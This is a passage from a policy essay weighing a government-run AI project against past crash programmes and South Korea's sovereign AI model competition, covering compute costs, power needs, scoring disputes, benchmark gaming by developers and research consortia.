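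Developers who scale up a known training method are in roughly the same position as the radar laboratory, while those searching for a new method are more like the bomb project in 1942. Pursuing several methods in parallel costs less if managers can choose among them early. At the chip prices used earlier, five runs of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $1.1 billion, which a government could easily afford, but five runs of 10^28 FLOP would cost $110 billion. The Manhattan Project pursued five methods through the cheap stage and dropped some before the expensive one. An AI project could find this difficult if the differences between methods appear only in large runs.

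### Effects on the wider economy

Supporters sometimes add that a crash programme pays for itself through inventions that spread to other industries. The two best studies of this have conflicting results, probably because they cover different kinds of research.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected more than 2,200 OSRD contracts, worth over $9 billion at 2022 prices. They compared places and technologies that received a lot of wartime research with those that received none. Patenting in the two groups had followed the same trend before the war. By 1970 the most heavily funded were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than the unfunded. Later federal money helped, but neither that money nor further patents by the wartime inventors and companies explain the result. New firms had moved in, and local industries had grown up.

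To separate the effect of NASA's space-race spending from its tendency to spend where firms were already strong, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet spacecraft in *Moonshot* (2025) to list the technologies that space travel needed. They then searched US patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already worked on those technologies. These industries grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to others, Kantor said in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). The study found no sign that other local industries or neighbouring counties benefited, even by 1992, and little evidence of higher productivity.

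Each dollar of space spending raised output by about 30 cents. General government spending typically raises it by 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works. The 2023 draft put the increase from space spending at $1.60 per dollar, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. The data cover only manufacturing in large urban counties and leave out NASA's own laboratories and its grants to universities.

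Kantor's explanation is that NASA quickly combined existing technologies and added little new knowledge. OSRD worked on electronics when the field was young. AI is also a young field, so the more optimistic OSRD study may be the closer comparison, but both studies measure research that the government added. A centralised project that took over companies' research would mostly replace work they were already doing, so the government could not count all the resulting inventions as benefits of its spending.

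### The companies already spend more

Adjusting old budgets for inflation makes them look small, because the economy has grown much faster than prices. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for Epoch AI, instead takes the share of national output that each programme used in its most expensive year and applies it to today's economy of about $30.5 trillion. The table does the same for the other programmes. It also includes the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware).

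| Spending in the peak year | Share of US output | Same share of today's output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo alone | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| All of NASA | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Federal energy research after the 1973 oil crisis | 0.1% | about $30 billion |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | 0.06% | about $18 billion |
| Four companies' investment plans, 2026 | 2.4% | $725 billion |

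The four companies therefore planned to spend about six times the Manhattan Project's peak (725 ÷ 122) and three times NASA's (725 ÷ 244). That total overstates their spending on frontier AI, because they also build warehouses and ordinary cloud services, some of them abroad, and use many of their AI chips to run finished models. OpenAI's planned $50 billion for compute is a better measure of what one developer uses, and is about 40 per cent of the Manhattan Project's peak.

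A determined US government could outspend any single AI developer. Outspending the companies that build the data centres would be much harder, and the government would be competing with them for the same chips. If chipmakers could not expand quickly, much of the extra money would go into higher chip prices.

### How large a national training run could be

Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run when they wrote. The estimate assumes that the project pools private computing resources and receives as large a share of the economy as the biggest earlier programmes did.

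They estimated this in two ways. In the first, the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 per cent of it on hardware, and the chips that a dollar buys get 30 per cent faster each year. That is equivalent to spending $779 billion on chips at the starting price. The project then trains for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation, and uses less precise arithmetic that doubles the chips' speed:

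$779 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The second method starts from the AI hardware already in the United States, then worth about $99 billion, and adds future purchases of about $230 billion a year, based on Nvidia's sales. By the end of 2027, the total is equivalent to 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho calculate that these could do around 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, or about 1.9 × 10^29 under the first method's assumptions.

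The second method counts chips that companies were going to buy anyway, so most of the gain would come from using them all to train one model. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, about as much as a year of normal growth. A government would have to take or rent the chips, but would not need to add many.

Parts of the estimate are out of date. Private investment has grown well beyond the $244 billion a year that once looked like an extraordinary national effort. No government has pooled the chips, and a project that began in October 2026 would have fifteen months left instead of thirty. Developers normally work up to a much larger run through a series of smaller ones, and Berg and Ho acknowledge that more money cannot easily speed this up.

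Their estimate of 7.4 gigawatts for 27 million H100 equivalents, somewhat more than New York City's average consumption, looks too low. At the power rating they use, that many actual H100s would need 38 gigawatts. Newer chips are more efficient, but an improvement of 40 per cent a year explains only part of the difference. The rest appears to come from assuming that chips at 40 per cent utilisation draw 40 per cent of their rated power, when in practice they draw most of it. The estimate also looks low against the budget, since three years of spending at $230 billion a year would pay for 16 to 18 gigawatts at $38 billion to $44 billion per gigawatt.

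This matters if the project uses one very large site. Berg and Ho point out that power companies planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants for 2027, which is enough for their figure but only about half of the higher figure of 17 gigawatts. They also suggest expanding the data centres planned at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, drawing electricity from nearby power stations. They estimate that the extra demand would be about 2 per cent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 per cent of Pennsylvania's. At 17 gigawatts, it would be about 9 per cent of Texas's or 26 per cent of Pennsylvania's. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, with a capacity of about 0.95 gigawatts. Spreading the run across several sites would ease the power shortage but make the chips harder to coordinate.

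### What three to ten times larger would mean

This table shows what the larger runs MacAskill wants would require. The first row starts from the $17 billion run projected earlier for 2030. The next two start from a 10^27 FLOP run on H100s. The final two show how long the advantage would last.

| | Ordinary run | Three times larger | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one run in 2030 | $17 billion | $50 billion | $170 billion |
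| H100s needed for eight weeks | 800,000 | 2.4 million | 8 million |
| Electricity for those chips | 1.1 GW | 3.4 GW | 11 GW |
| Lead if a rival's compute grows fourfold a year | none | 10 months | 20 months |
| Lead if its methods also become three times more efficient each year | none | 5 months | 11 months |

Pooling the leading American companies' chips would be enough for the threefold increase. The tenfold increase would require either about twice as many chips or shifting some from research to the final run. That shift would not be worthwhile if the research would have found better methods.

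The lead is short in either case. A project that spent $170 billion on one run in 2030 would gain less than a year on a rival that was improving its methods as well as adding chips, and it would use up that lead whenever it paused. To stay ahead, it would have to pay for a run ten times larger in each generation.

### What a state can add

Companies already know how to raise money, order chips and build data centres. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, and even 16 months would have been impressive for a similar project. Power plants take much longer, historically about five years for those above 3 gigawatts. A government can help by speeding up permits, giving power equipment priority and letting developers build on public land. In July 2025 the US Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge.

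The value of a government promise to buy chips would depend on its timing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that investment and the supply of chips and electricity can all keep growing at about their present pace until the end of the decade. It lists a loss of investor confidence and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown. A government order placed during a boom would mostly lengthen the queue for chips, but one placed after a fall in investment could keep work going on a chip factory or power plant.

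A state can offer secure sites and help from its intelligence services, which no company can buy. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. That may be exaggerated, but either way a government could help protect private data centres without owning the models.

Governments could provide cheaper kinds of help, as Warp Speed did. Army engineers supervised the expansion of vaccine factories, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians who installed equipment. AI companies also depend on foreign specialists, and speeding up their visas would cost the government almost nothing.

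### Public computing so far

President Trump began the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. He told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform for research. The order provided no money. The department announced $320 million of investment the following month, equal to a little more than two days of OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that agreed to take part, so the mission relies on private developers rather than replacing them.

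The department's existing machines are large by scientific standards. El Capitan, which it uses mainly for nuclear weapons research, cost about $600 million and has some 44,500 chips, each about as fast as an H100 for AI training. El Capitan has less than 3 per cent of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. In October 2025 the department announced a much bigger machine, Solstice, which it will build with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory. Solstice will have 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which would match the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. If scientists gave up the whole machine, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under three weeks, but a 10^27 FLOP run would take about six months.

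The European Union is planning four or five "AI gigafactories", public-private data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. JUPITER in Germany, Europe's largest public AI machine at the time of the plan, has about 24,000. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for the gigafactories in February 2025, but this equals only about 12 days of the four American companies' planned investment. If five sites used Blackwell chips, together they would have the computing power of about 1.25 million H100s, less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and different companies and researchers would share it. One site could train a model close to today's frontier, but keeping up afterwards would require new chips every few years.

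### A clear goal, one buyer and no larger rival

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with the federal energy research that followed the 1973 oil crisis. The energy research cost more in total ($118 billion at 2008 prices, over 35 years) and is generally considered less successful. Anyone could tell when the Manhattan Project and Apollo had met their goals, whereas energy officials wanted supplies that were cheap, clean and secure, and these aims sometimes conflicted. A government could set a similarly clear goal for AI by ordering a training run of a certain size or a model that passes a certain test, but there is no agreed way to tell when "artificial general intelligence" has been achieved. A project meant to be safe and accountable as well as fast would also have several goals, as the energy programme did.

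The government was also the main customer for the bomb and the moon landing, so it could decide what it needed and pay whatever that cost. Energy technology had to win private buyers. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which backed projects too risky for industry, closed in 1986 after falling oil prices helped undermine it. Except for military and intelligence systems, the government is not the main customer for AI, since most users are businesses and individuals. They could help pay for the project, but they would also expect it to keep improving products unrelated to its security mission.

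The earlier programmes also did not have to compete with a larger private effort. No company was producing enriched uranium for sale in 1942 or offering flights to the moon in 1961, and federal money created most of the capacity those projects used. In AI, private companies already own the capacity and are spending on more of it at a faster rate than any peacetime government has spent on research. A US project would therefore have to get most of its chips from these companies, by contract or by compulsion. A smaller country without such companies would have to compete with them to buy chips.

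## Choosing developers and dropping those that fail

A government that pays for AI training has to decide which developers to support and when to stop supporting them. Stopping is usually harder, because by then the developer has staff, contracts and political allies. The economist Alice Amsden thought South Korea's government had handled both decisions unusually well, and that this explained much of the country's success with industrial policy.

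### Support in return for results

Many poor countries subsidised industry after the Second World War. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), Amsden argued that South Korea differed from most of them by demanding results in return. Korean firms got cheap loans, protection from imports and permission to enter new industries, but they had to meet targets, above all for exports. President Park reviewed export figures at monthly meetings. When the carmaker Shinjin failed in the 1970s, the state-controlled banks gave its business to Daewoo instead of rescuing its owners.

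Amsden later called this arrangement a "reciprocal control mechanism", in which a firm's support is adjusted according to how its results compare with a standard.

Exports were a good measure of a firm's performance because they depended on foreign customers. A shipping company in Athens had no reason to please the Korean government, and bank records showed whether it had paid. Firms could still cheat. In the 1980s, some Turkish exporters inflated their invoices to collect subsidies for goods that were worth less or did not exist. A Korean firm could also sell abroad at a loss and recover the money at home, where import barriers left its customers little choice.

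A simple model shows what the mechanism needs. Suppose a firm can work hard, at a cost of c, or coast. Hard work raises its chance of meeting the target from p₀ to p₁. A firm that misses the target loses future support worth V, but only if the government carries out its threat, which it does with probability q. The firm works hard if

(p₁ − p₀) × q × V > c

Suppose continued support is worth 100 to the firm (V), hard work costs it 20 (c), and hard work raises its chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent. The firm then works hard if it thinks the government is more than 50 per cent likely to withdraw support after a failure. But if the firm can game the measure, so that it passes 70 per cent of the time even when it coasts, hard work gains it at most 10. That is less than the 20 it costs, so the firm would coast even if it were certain to lose support after failing.

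The threat of being dropped also tends to weaken as firms grow. Daewoo expanded on borrowed money until it collapsed in 1999, owing tens of billions of dollars. By then its failure endangered the banks and suppliers that depended on it, so the government could not drop it as easily as it had dropped Shinjin.

### Where subsidies paid off and where they didn't

The most favourable evidence comes from South Korea's drive of 1973 to 1979 to build up steel, other metals, ships, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The government steered credit to these industries. About half of all domestic credit at the time consisted of subsidised "policy loans", with interest rates averaging 5 percentage points below those on ordinary loans. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, used industry records from 1967 to 1986 to compare the targeted industries with the rest of manufacturing, before and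 after the drive began. The estimate is

effect = change in targeted industries − change in other industries

Output in the targeted industries grew by over 100 per cent relative to the others, and labour productivity rose by over 15 per cent. Korea also became 10 percentage points more likely to be competitive on world markets in the targeted industries. The other industries did not shrink, and Lane found no sign that the drive had taken investment from them. Many of the gains outlasted the policy, and some appeared only after it ended.

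This is good evidence that the drive as a whole worked, but weaker evidence for Amsden's explanation, because Lane compares industries rather than firms and so cannot separate the effect of dropping bad performers from that of cheap credit. The planners also drew on Japan's experience, studying which industries had succeeded there and borrowing parts of a Japanese plan.

China's support for shipbuilding had much worse returns. No reliable record of the subsidies exists, so Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, inferred them from the shipyards' behaviour. They estimated what it cost firms to enter the industry, invest and build ships before and after the policies began, partly by comparing China with other countries. They then simulated the industry without the support. They estimated that the support totalled 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), of which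 431 billion helped new yards to open, 156 billion supported production and 37 billion supported investment.

From 2006 to 2013, China's shipbuilding policy raised the country's share of the world market by over 40 per cent, mostly by taking business from Japan and South Korea. But every 100 yuan of subsidy added only 18 yuan to the lifetime profits of Chinese shipbuilders. Subsidies for new yards were the least effective because they attracted small, inefficient firms, many of which stood idle when demand fell after the financial crisis. Production and investment subsidies favoured large, efficient yards.

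A firm target alone is not enough. The government set targets in tonnes and met them years early, but a tonnage target rewards building a ship even when the ship is worth less than it cost. Market share can also mislead, because a subsidised company can gain it by charging less.

Results improved after the government began consolidating the industry and concentrated support on a "White List" of yards. Barwick and colleagues found that choosing low-cost yards greatly reduced the waste. But the actual list favoured state-owned yards over some of the most efficient ones. Barwick and colleagues also found that support during a slump would have raised the industry's long-run profits almost twice as effectively as support during a boom, when building is more expensive and inefficient firms survive easily.

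Japan's record suggests that governments can choose the wrong industries to help. Beason and Weinstein (1996) compared cheap loans, subsidies, tariffs and tax relief across 13 sectors of the Japanese economy between 1955 and 1990. Slow-growing sectors such as mining received a disproportionate share, and the study found no evidence that the support had raised productivity. Helping slow-growing sectors isn't necessarily wasteful if market failures are holding them back, but the lack of any productivity gain is harder to excuse. Declining industries have more workers and owners to lobby for help than the industries that could replace them.

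Competition between recipients may reduce this problem. Aghion and five colleagues (2015), in *Industrial Policy and Competition*, studied large and medium-sized Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. They measured how evenly a sector's subsidies were spread with an index of the form

spread = 1 − (sum of the squares of each firm's share)

The index of how widely subsidies are spread is 0 if one firm gets everything, 0.5 if two firms get half each, and 0.8 if five firms get equal shares. Subsidies were associated with faster productivity growth in sectors where competition was strong and where many firms shared the money. A lone recipient can live off its subsidy, but a firm whose competitors are also subsidised still has to improve. Better-run local governments may also have spread their subsidies more widely, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

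The shipbuilding study found that China spread money over many yards and wasted most of it. Most of that money paid firms to enter the industry, and inefficient ones accepted. A government can avoid this while still supporting several firms if it chooses ones that have already shown they can do the work, then drops the weakest. For AI, it also has to give each firm enough chips to train a competitive model, which may limit support to one or two firms.

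### Concorde

Sometimes a government cannot carry out its threat to cancel a project even when it wants to. In November 1962 Britain and France signed a treaty to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner they expected to cost £150 million to £170 million to develop. The treaty had no clause allowing either country to leave on its own. When a new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, its lawyers warned that France could sue for damages in the International Court of Justice, and Britain stayed in.

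In January 1973, Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde. Despite this sign of weak demand, the British and French governments carried on, and development eventually cost more than £1 billion. Only the two countries' own state airlines put the aircraft into regular service, with seven each. Concorde failed as an investment, although it met its technical goal and flew passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years.

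A government should continue a project if the value of finishing it exceeds the remaining cost. If it has spent 900 and needs another 300 to finish something worth 200, it should stop, because the 900 is gone either way. Ministers find this difficult because stopping makes the loss visible. Economists call the mistake of counting past spending the "Concorde fallacy".

An AI project run by several governments could easily end up in the same position. Belfield's allied partnership would let members withdraw after a pilot, and the proposed Public AI Company would have a plan for closing it. Such terms have to be in the founding agreement, because once a member benefits from the project, it has no reason to agree to them.

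### South Korea's AI competition

South Korea is now applying performance discipline to AI developers. In June 2025 its science ministry began a competition to create "sovereign" AI models, meaning models that the country can build and control without relying on foreign developers. The models were meant to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage, and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained.

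The teams get computing power, data and the right to call themselves official "K-AI" developers. The state is lending each of the three teams that reached the latest stage about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for six months. Each loan is worth about 40 billion won ($30 million), according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. Because this support lapses every six months, the government can withdraw it without closing a company or breaking a long contract.

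At the rates used earlier, 1,000 of these chips could perform about 10^25 FLOP in six months if a team used them for nothing else, a tenth of what a 10^26 FLOP run requires. The teams have other computers, but the public chips alone would not be enough for any of them to train a frontier model.

The first evaluation, in January 2026, gave 40 points for benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing models), 35 for expert opinion and 25 for user opinion. It eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver, one of the favourites, failed because the ministry found that it had adapted existing foreign models, whereas the rules required teams to train their own from scratch, as The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project* reported. Such a rule makes sense if independence is the aim, but it doesn't measure how good a model is.

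The ministry had meant to keep four teams, so it announced an extra round to fill the empty place, open to newcomers and to the teams it had just dropped. Naver Cloud and NC AI refused to re-enter, as did Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). Motif Technologies, a start-up, took the place. People in the industry complained that the change was abrupt and that the rewards were small for the risk. The harm from losing in public can outweigh the benefit of borrowed chips, so strong firms may stay away.

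### A scoring rule that decided the result

The second evaluation, in August 2026, dropped Motif, although it had the highest score on the Intelligence Index, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. The ministry said that Motif had lost on usability and practical application (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

Motif objected. It asked for the detailed scores, the reasons behind the experts' marks and whether users had known which company made each model, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry had published only the names of the survivors, and later the best score in each category. After the other teams agreed, it released everything. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the results:

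| Team | Index, out of 100 | Points for the index (25) | Korean benchmarks (15) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The ministry converted the index into points by dividing it by roughly four. Motif also challenged this conversion, which shrank its lead over LG from 16 to about 4 points. If the ministry had instead given the best team the full 25 points and the others a proportional share, Motif would have finished on 78.9 and LG on about 77.6, so LG would have been eliminated. But if the ministry had scaled every category this way, Motif would have come last by about half a point. None of these formulas is obviously right, and the choice among them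 determined which company stayed.

The Korean benchmarks hardly affected the result, because all four teams scored within 0.7 points of one another. Most of the difference came from ratings by ten outside experts, 49 specialist users (mainly heads of AI start-ups) and 185 members of the public. The ministry had picked the public panel at random from about 1,400 applicants and checked for conflicts of interest. Even so, people may rate a famous company's product more highly if they know who made it, and Motif was much less well known than LG or SK Telecom.

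The measure used to judge developers should be hard for either the government or the developers to influence. The ministry revises the development targets every six months because AI changes so quickly, and it agrees the criteria with the teams beforehand, according to Segye Ilbo's *벤치마크 1위 모티프, '독파모' 탈락… "평가 기준 공개하라"*. Consultation makes later complaints less convincing, and a fixed target would soon have become too easy. But this approach gives both sides influence over the measure, whereas a Korean exporter in the 1970s could not negotiate with the government over what foreign buyers would think of its steel.

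### From several teams to one large investment

On the day the scores came out, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, publicly doubted whether the system still made sense when AI was changing every three to six months. In October the government announced a separate frontier AI programme, in which it plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Private investors must match the money.

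The vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, explained the change in an interview (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*). The ministry had asked companies and experts whether giving the competing teams more chips would close the gap with the frontier. They agreed that the ministry had to concentrate its resources instead. Ryu said that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic, but he hoped to come close to the best Chinese open models.

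His argument about scale is strong. The three remaining teams together have about 3,000 public chips, equivalent to perhaps 7,500 H100s, while OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. But merging the teams would not have helped much either, since their combined total is less than half a per cent of OpenAI's. Most of the improvement would come from the extra money. Even if each new chip matched ten H100s in performance, which is a generous assumption, the programme would have about 6 per cent of what OpenAI had a year earlier.

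The new design also makes it harder to drop a developer. The government can let a six-month loan of chips lapse, but it can recover an investment in a company only by selling the shares, which will be worth little if the company has failed. Ministers would then have to announce a loss of public money as well as a disappointing model. The state-owned Korea Development Bank, which made most of the policy loans from specialised lenders during the heavy-industry drive, will assess the investment. A bank can check whether a company is likely to repay its investors, but the government can't learn from that whether a training method will work.

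Bae told parliament that officials had first considered giving the frontier work to the competition's two winners. They decided to invite new applications instead because they feared that raising a winner's support from about 1,000 chips to over 10,000 would bring accusations of favouritism, according to 이 (2026), in *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다*. The competition will continue, with two winners due in February 2027, but the government has not decided what they will receive. Ryu said that it was considering giving them some advantage in the new programme.

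This uncertainty reduces V, the value of future support, which makes firms work hard. Companies also learn that the rules may change after they have spent their own money. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes experts who wonder whether anyone will use the competition's models if the frontier programme succeeds. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to state its goals clearly, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

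### How close the Korean models are

The competition has produced capable models. The programme's best result on the main international index came from Motif, a firm it had added as a replacement and then dropped. In August, the ministry ranked Motif's model tenth in the world and the best from any country other than the United States and China.

LG's response to its poor benchmark score shows how strongly developers react to benchmarks. LG led on benchmarks in January but came last of the four in August. In November it released an improved model and reported that its score on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, had risen from 16.9 to 74.6 in eight weeks. 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, points out that LG measured this itself, compared its model with one of DeepSeek's lighter models and published no Korean-language scores. LG had also cut the number of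 languages from ten to two. The new model may well be much better at office work, but outsiders cannot tell from these figures how much of the gain would carry over to tasks LG had not prepared for.

In December the minister claimed that South Korea's free public AI services had reached 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign ones, as ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026) reported. SK Telecom, Kakao and KT had built the services, which were due to launch on 15 December. Kakao took part even though it had failed to make the shortlist for another public programme, the model competition.

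Independent scores were far lower. On 2 December four Korean models scored between 8 and 14 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 66 for the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, according to IThome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. These scores do not directly contradict the minister's claim of 90 per cent, since a service can combine several models with search and other tools, and the rules allow limited use of foreign ones. But he did not say which services he had compared or how, so nobody can check the claim.

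### Japan

Japan also began by spreading its support. Since 2024 a government programme called GENIAC has helped start-ups, universities and larger companies pay for computing. Developers must compete for grants in each funding round, but the grants are small compared with the cost of a frontier training run, and many go to specialised models.

In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a much more concentrated plan. The government would provide about 1 trillion yen ($6 billion to $7 billion) over five years for a new company, with the technology group SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks among the participants. The company would build a large general model for Japanese firms to use, especially in robots and factories. Korea wants to reach about the same sum, including private money. Both countries have therefore concluded that small grants to many developers will not produce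 a frontier model, and both are moving to fund fewer developers, which leaves them fewer to compare.

A government can still discipline developers under a five-year plan if it releases the money in stages. Officials must be able to end the payments after an annual review, and they must have another developer to fund. Finding one will be hard if the country's strongest developers have all joined the same company.

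### Benchmarks

Benchmarks are the obvious substitute for the foreign buyer in judging AI developers. They are quick and inexpensive, and anyone can run them on a publicly available model. But developers can train a model for the test. During Korea's second round, critics accused participants of doing this, a practice known as "benchmaxing". The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation. That finding counts against the crudest form of cheating but does not rule out ordinary preparation for a known type of question, which is hard to prove.

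Choosing which results to publish has a similar effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good models take a test whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. A government can prevent this by allowing each team only one submission.

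Benchmarks also change. SK Telecom's model scored 35 on the Intelligence Index in August and 9 in December, after Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index. The model had not become worse, but a contract that promised support for any model above 30 would have become meaningless. A target relative to the leader, like Korea's 95 per cent, avoids this problem but can hide a large difference in failure rates. If the leader completes 98 of 100 tasks and a Korean model completes 93, the Korean model has about 95 per cent of the leader's score but fails three and a half times as often.

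If an outside body wrote a new secret test for each round, the test would be harder to game but more expensive. The losers would also have more reason to distrust a test they could not examine. Even when nobody cheats, official testers can be wrong about what matters.

### Paying customers

Sales are closer to Amsden's yardstick. A business that renews a contract after a year has probably found the model useful, whatever its benchmark scores. Sales abroad are even better evidence, because foreign customers can easily buy an American model or download a Chinese one instead.

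Revenue has to come from people who had a choice and paid the full price. Korea's new public services meet neither condition. They are free, and each group of developers must get at least 50 per cent of its model use from its own Korean-trained models and at least another 30 per cent from those of other Korean firms. Heavy use would show that people like free AI, but the quotas would determine whose models they used. LG is also giving away access to its latest model, which may help it find faults and attract customers later but delays any test of whether people will pay for it.

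Subsidies can also distort foreign sales, as they did in shipbuilding. An AI developer that borrows government chips for free could charge less than it costs to run its model and report rapid growth. The government would need to subtract from revenue the cost of serving customers, including the market price of the chips it had lent.

Some of the project's most important work would have no customers, so officials would have to judge it themselves. For example, the government might want a model that finds weaknesses in the country's computer systems, or research on controlling more capable models, and it could not sell either freely.

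Performance targets can also conflict with safety. If a developer must show progress every six months and pauses for three months because a test has revealed dangerous behaviour, it may miss its target and lose its chips. This gives it a reason to ignore the test. The government could excuse delays for safety, but developers that were late for other reasons would then claim that they had paused for safety. The government would need independent inspectors to check these claims, and their decisions would have to be separate from decisions about funding.

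### Rival projects

A government can judge why a developer failed better by comparing it with rivals than by relying on a fixed target alone. If three developers all miss a deadline, the task was probably harder than expected, but if only one misses it, that developer is more likely at fault. Having several developers also lets a government drop one without giving up the goal. Korea could eliminate Naver because LG, SK Telecom and Upstage remained.

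Authorising only one developer removes both advantages at home. That developer can blame any delay on the difficulty of the work, and if the government stops paying, frontier training stops too. The developer knows this, so q in the earlier formula falls close to zero however clearly the contract describes the penalty.

Foreign developers would still offer a comparison, as long as they published their models. This is useful to Korea, which wants to come close to matching the best Chinese models and can test its own against them. It is less useful to a project that leads the world, because nobody is ahead of it and its closest foreign rivals may keep their best work secret. A worldwide ban like the one in the MAGIC proposal would remove the comparison completely.

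### Competing teams inside one project

Supporters of a single project can reply that it could have more than one team, as the American nuclear weapons programme did. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, to compete with Los Alamos. Livermore's first two test devices, in 1953, produced far smaller explosions than planned. The government kept the laboratory open, and Livermore later designed the warhead for the first Polaris submarine missiles.

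Livermore also shows the danger of dropping teams too quickly, since a strict rule would have closed it before it designed anything useful. A good team with an 80 per cent chance of passing each evaluation has only a 51 per cent chance of passing three in a row. The two laboratories could disagree because each had its own director, staff and budget. Their work was also easy to evaluate, because instruments recorded how large each explosion was.

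AI teams inside one project could compete in the same way if each had a guaranteed share of the chips and an outside body tested their models. They would probably compete better on research than on cost control. In a market, a team rejected by its managers can look for another investor, as many founders of AI companies have done. An exclusive project would leave the team with no other backer, so the managers would not find out if they had been wrong to reject it.

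Second teams are also easy targets for budget cuts. The F-35 fighter, Belfield's model for an allied AI partnership, was originally meant to have two competing engines. The US government stopped funding the second in 2011 to save money, although the engine's supporters argued that competition would lower the price in the long run. A duplicate training run would be open to the same objection every year. The project's founding law could protect a second team's budget for a fixed period, say five years, and require a public explanation before anyone closed the team.

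### Who can judge, and who can be replaced

Reciprocal control worked in Korea when outsiders judged the results and the state had another firm to turn to. A country catching up in AI partly meets the first condition. Its developers can sell abroad, and it can compare their models with foreign ones, but public money and home-market quotas make sales less informative, and developers can prepare for benchmarks. It meets the second condition only while it supports several capable developers. South Korea still does, though its frontier programme may end with only one.

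Neither condition holds for an exclusive project at the frontier. Its domestic customers cannot choose a rival, and the state cannot replace it without rebuilding the alternatives it has closed. Internal teams would restore part of the second condition, since managers could drop one team and keep the others, but this would not give the state a way to replace the managers themselves.

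## Getting rival companies to share what they know

A government that keeps several developers competing can compare them and drop the weakest, but it pays for the same research several times because rivals hide their results. A research consortium tries to reduce this secrecy while keeping the competition. Companies that sell competing products pay into a joint laboratory, lend it staff and share its results, while each continues its own research.

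Japan and the United States both tried to get rival companies to share what they knew about computer chips, and Japan tried again with artificial intelligence. Most of the details below come from *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983), a case study of Japan's VLSI project, and *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), a statistical study of the American consortium SEMATECH.

| | VLSI project | SEMATECH | Fifth Generation project |
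|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1976, for four years | 1987, with no fixed end | 1982, for about ten years |
| Members | 5 Japanese chip and computer makers | 14 American chipmakers | 9 Japanese companies |
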